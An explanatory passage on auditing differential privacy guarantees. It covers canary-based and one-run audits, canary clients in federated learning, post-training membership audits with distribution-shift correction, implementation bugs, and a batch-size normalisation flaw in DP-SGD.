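The number of runs caps what an audit can show. Suppose the attack is right in all 1,000 runs with the canary and all 1,000 without it. The 95% limits are then 99.7% for detection and 0.3% for false alarms, and

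ln(0.997 / 0.003) ≈ 5.8

If both limits must hold together with 95% confidence, the result is 5.6, the ceiling Liu and Xiong give for 1,000 trials. A system with no privacy would get the same score as one with ε = 10. To certify that ε is at least 10, the auditor would need about 66,000 perfect runs of each kind.

An audit gives a lower limit on the true ε. If that limit exceeds the claimed value, the claim is false, apart from the small chance of error the auditor accepted. If it is lower, the claim may be true, or the attack may have been weak, the canary badly chosen or the runs too few. A result of 0.5 therefore means only that ε is at least 0.5, subject to the same chance of error. When the lower limit is close to the value in the proof, no better proof could lower that value much, but an audit with a different canary might still give a result above it.

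To check the code, the auditor can use an extreme record as the canary in an otherwise empty dataset, where its influence is easiest to see. Estimating the risk to patients requires realistic canaries, which usually show less leakage.

### Many canaries in one training run

Few organisations can train a large model 2,000 times for an audit. In 2023, Thomas Steinke and colleagues published a method that needs only one training run. As Liu and Xiong describe it, the auditor prepares many canaries and flips a coin to decide whether to include each one in the training data. After training, the auditor guesses which canaries were included and may skip any they are unsure about.

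With δ = 0, the number of correct guesses can't reliably exceed what the auditor would get from independent guesses that are each right with probability

e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

If ε = 1, each guess has at most a 73% chance of being correct. An auditor who gets 90 of 100 guesses right can therefore reject ε = 1, since a score that high would occur in fewer than one in 10,000 audits if ε were 1. At 95% confidence, this result rules out values of ε up to about 1.6. Even 100 correct guesses out of 100 would rule out only values up to 3.5.

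Xiang and colleagues found that earlier one-run methods underestimated the true ε whenever δ was above zero, even in an idealised test with plain Gaussian noise. They traced part of the gap to the skipped guesses. When an auditor releases only the most confident guesses, the calculation needs to account for their selection from a larger set. With this correction, they obtained tight results from a single run, including for noisy sums over random batches. Their method improves only the calculation of ε from the guesses, so a poor attack still produces a low value.

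Canaries can also interfere with one another, since they all influence the same model and many attacks rank them against each other. Liu and Xiong's method, UniAud, uses artificial canaries designed to be unrelated and evaluates each one separately. It matched the results of audits with thousands of runs, using only the model's outputs. Canaries in a real training run can make the model less accurate, so a second version trains the model on the canaries and the main task as separate goals, with only a small loss of accuracy.

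### Canary clients

An auditor tests a guarantee for whole clients by adding an artificial client instead of an artificial record. *Canaries in the Bank* (Aketi, Ullah and Gade, 2026) cites two such methods for federated learning. CANIFE uses canaries designed to be easy to detect, while a one-shot method by Galen Andrew and colleagues uses random ones. Both are meant to disturb the ordinary clients' training as little as possible.

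Aketi and colleagues audited a federated system in which clients share votes instead of gradients. The server sends every client the same list of 8,192 artificial texts, and each client votes for those most like its own. The server sees only noisy totals. The auditor replaced 64 of the texts with probes that a canary client would vote for, then ran the noisy count a million times with the canary among the eligible clients and a million times without it. The proven upper bound on ε was 1.695.

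| Canary and probes | ε on restaurant and business reviews | ε on tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Real user, original list | 0.268 | 0.252 |
| Real user, best paraphrases of the user's texts | 0.560 | 0.682 |
| Artificial user with random strings, best probes | 1.110 | 1.088 |

An auditor who tried only natural text might have concluded that the system leaked less than half of what the proof allows. Random strings came closer to that limit because no ordinary user votes for them, so the canary's votes stand out. Each figure is the highest from five canaries, and Aketi and colleagues used stricter confidence limits to account for the five attempts. Without this correction, an auditor who tries many canaries and reports the best result will sometimes appear to refute a true claim by chance.

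### Auditing a model after training

A regulator may receive a finished model and have no way to insert canaries. Cebere and colleagues propose an audit for this case that uses records known to have been in the training data (members) and records known not to have been (non-members).

The members and non-members of the training set may differ for reasons unrelated to the model. If all the members are books from before 2020 and the non-members are from after 2023, an attacker can separate them by vocabulary alone. An ordinary audit would then report a leak even from a model that had learned nothing. The same could happen if an auditor compared one hospital's patients with another's, since the hospitals may treat different age groups.

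Cebere and colleagues therefore train a separate classifier to estimate, without using the model, how likely each record is to be a member. If the estimate is 50%, a correct guess from the attack is good evidence of leakage, so the audit keeps it. If the estimate is 80%, the odds of membership are already four to one without the model, so the audit keeps only a quarter of correct guesses. At 99%, it keeps about one in 99.

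The test used the language model GPT-2-small, with artificial texts as non-members. After 150 passes through the training data, the uncorrected audit gave a lower limit of 1.856 for μ. The corrected lower limits ranged from 0.670 to 0.758, depending on the classifier. The uncorrected limit is not valid because differences between real and artificial text inflate it.

The correction needs some overlap between the groups. When Cebere and colleagues compared emails from Enron with a collection of spam, their classifiers could separate the two almost perfectly without the model, and the corrected limit fell to zero. They also prove that no valid audit can work for every algorithm when the groups don't overlap at all.

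The proof compares two programs. The first answers "yes" to every Enron email and "no" to all spam, whatever its training data, so it is perfectly private. The second does the same but also answers "yes" to any record in its training data, so it would reveal whether it had been trained on a given spam email. If all the training data come from Enron, the two programs give identical answers, so an audit that rarely flags the private program as leaky must also rarely flag the leaky one.

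The audit also depends on the separate classifier, because the result will be too high if the classifier misses a difference between the groups. Other researchers can show that a classifier is inadequate by building a better one, but nobody can prove that a classifier has found every difference.

Groups that are too similar cause the opposite error. One collection of wildlife photographs contains near-identical frames taken moments apart. If one frame is in the training data and the next is a non-member, the model may respond similarly to both, and the audit will find little leakage even if the model has memorised the first. Two scans of one patient could have the same effect, so an auditor should keep all of a patient's scans in the same group.

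### Faulty proofs and faulty code

A guarantee can fail because the proof is wrong or because the code doesn't do what the proof assumes. NIST, the US standards institute, lists two common mistakes: adding the wrong amount of noise, and miscalculating how far one record can move the result. Suppose a program clips the average gradient of a batch of 64 examples at length 1 instead of clipping each example's gradient. One extreme record could then move the average by up to 2, while correct clipping would limit this to 1/64. Noise meant for the correct version would be 128 times too small.

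Ordinary software tests can miss such errors because they compare a program's output with one expected answer, and a private program's output changes from run to run. When the noise is too small, the model may also train normally and even become more accurate.

Some flaws come from how a computer runs the program. *Are We There Yet?* (2021) describes how rounding can expose a value that noise should hide. A computer can store only certain numbers, so some results may be possible when noise is added to 1 but not when it is added to 0. An attacker who sees one of those results knows that the hidden value was not 0. The program's running time can also depend on the private data.

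*Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), written for NIST, explains how organisations should assess claims of differential privacy. NIST slides on the 2023 draft describe implementation bugs as easy to introduce and hard to detect, and recommend well-tested libraries.

Errors in published proofs can go unnoticed for years. *Early Discoveries of Algorithm II* (Kulkarni, 2026) reports that an AI research agent called Algorithmist found an error in a 2020 proof about combining users' lists of items privately, and gave a counterexample with only three items. The agent then used a one-run audit to show that the algorithm's code also broke the claimed guarantee. A counterexample can show where the reasoning fails, and an audit can then show whether the failure affects the actual program.

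### A correction to DP-SGD

In *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) found a gap in the usual analysis of DP-SGD. The standard proof covers the noisy sum of clipped gradients, but most programs then divide that sum by either the actual batch size or the expected batch size, which is calculated from the size of the dataset. If the divisor depends on the private data, it can reveal whether a record is in the dataset.

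Suppose a dataset has either four or five records, and the program divides the noisy sum of gradients by the expected batch size. With five records, the divisor is a quarter larger, so the noise in the result is 20% smaller. The definition assumes an attacker who knows all the other records and can therefore subtract their gradients and measure the remaining noise. A model with 26,010 parameters provides 26,010 samples of the noise, enough to measure its size to within about 0.4%. The attacker can easily tell four records from five, even if the noise hides the fifth record's gradient well.

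Wang and colleagues audited four published training methods on datasets of four and five images. All four methods leaked more than their claimed guarantees allowed. Three of them use Opacus, Meta's widely used library for differential privacy. An earlier audit had also found that Opacus reported an ε of about 1.2 on small datasets even though the measured lower limit was about 2.5.

These audits covered a single training step and used settings chosen to make the gap large. With 60,000 records, one more record changes the noise by only 0.0017%. Even with a model of 1.5 million parameters, an attacker can estimate the size of the noise only to within about 0.06% per step, and would need about 1,200 steps before the difference was as large as the measurement error. Wang and colleagues calculate that methods that divide by the expected batch size still have a noticeably weaker guarantee than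 claimed at this scale, while the guarantee for the method that divides by the actual batch size stays close to the claimed one.

The original proof still holds when the divisor is the same with and without the record, because dividing by a fixed number reveals nothing more about the record. Recent versions of Opacus round the expected batch size down to a whole number, so adding one record usually, but not always, leaves the divisor unchanged.

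The problem matters most for federated clients with few records, such as a small clinic that adds its own noise. The clinic can divide by a constant agreed in advance. It should also avoid sending the server its exact number of records, which FedAvg normally uses to weight the updates, because the server would then know whether the clinic had trained on four patients or five.
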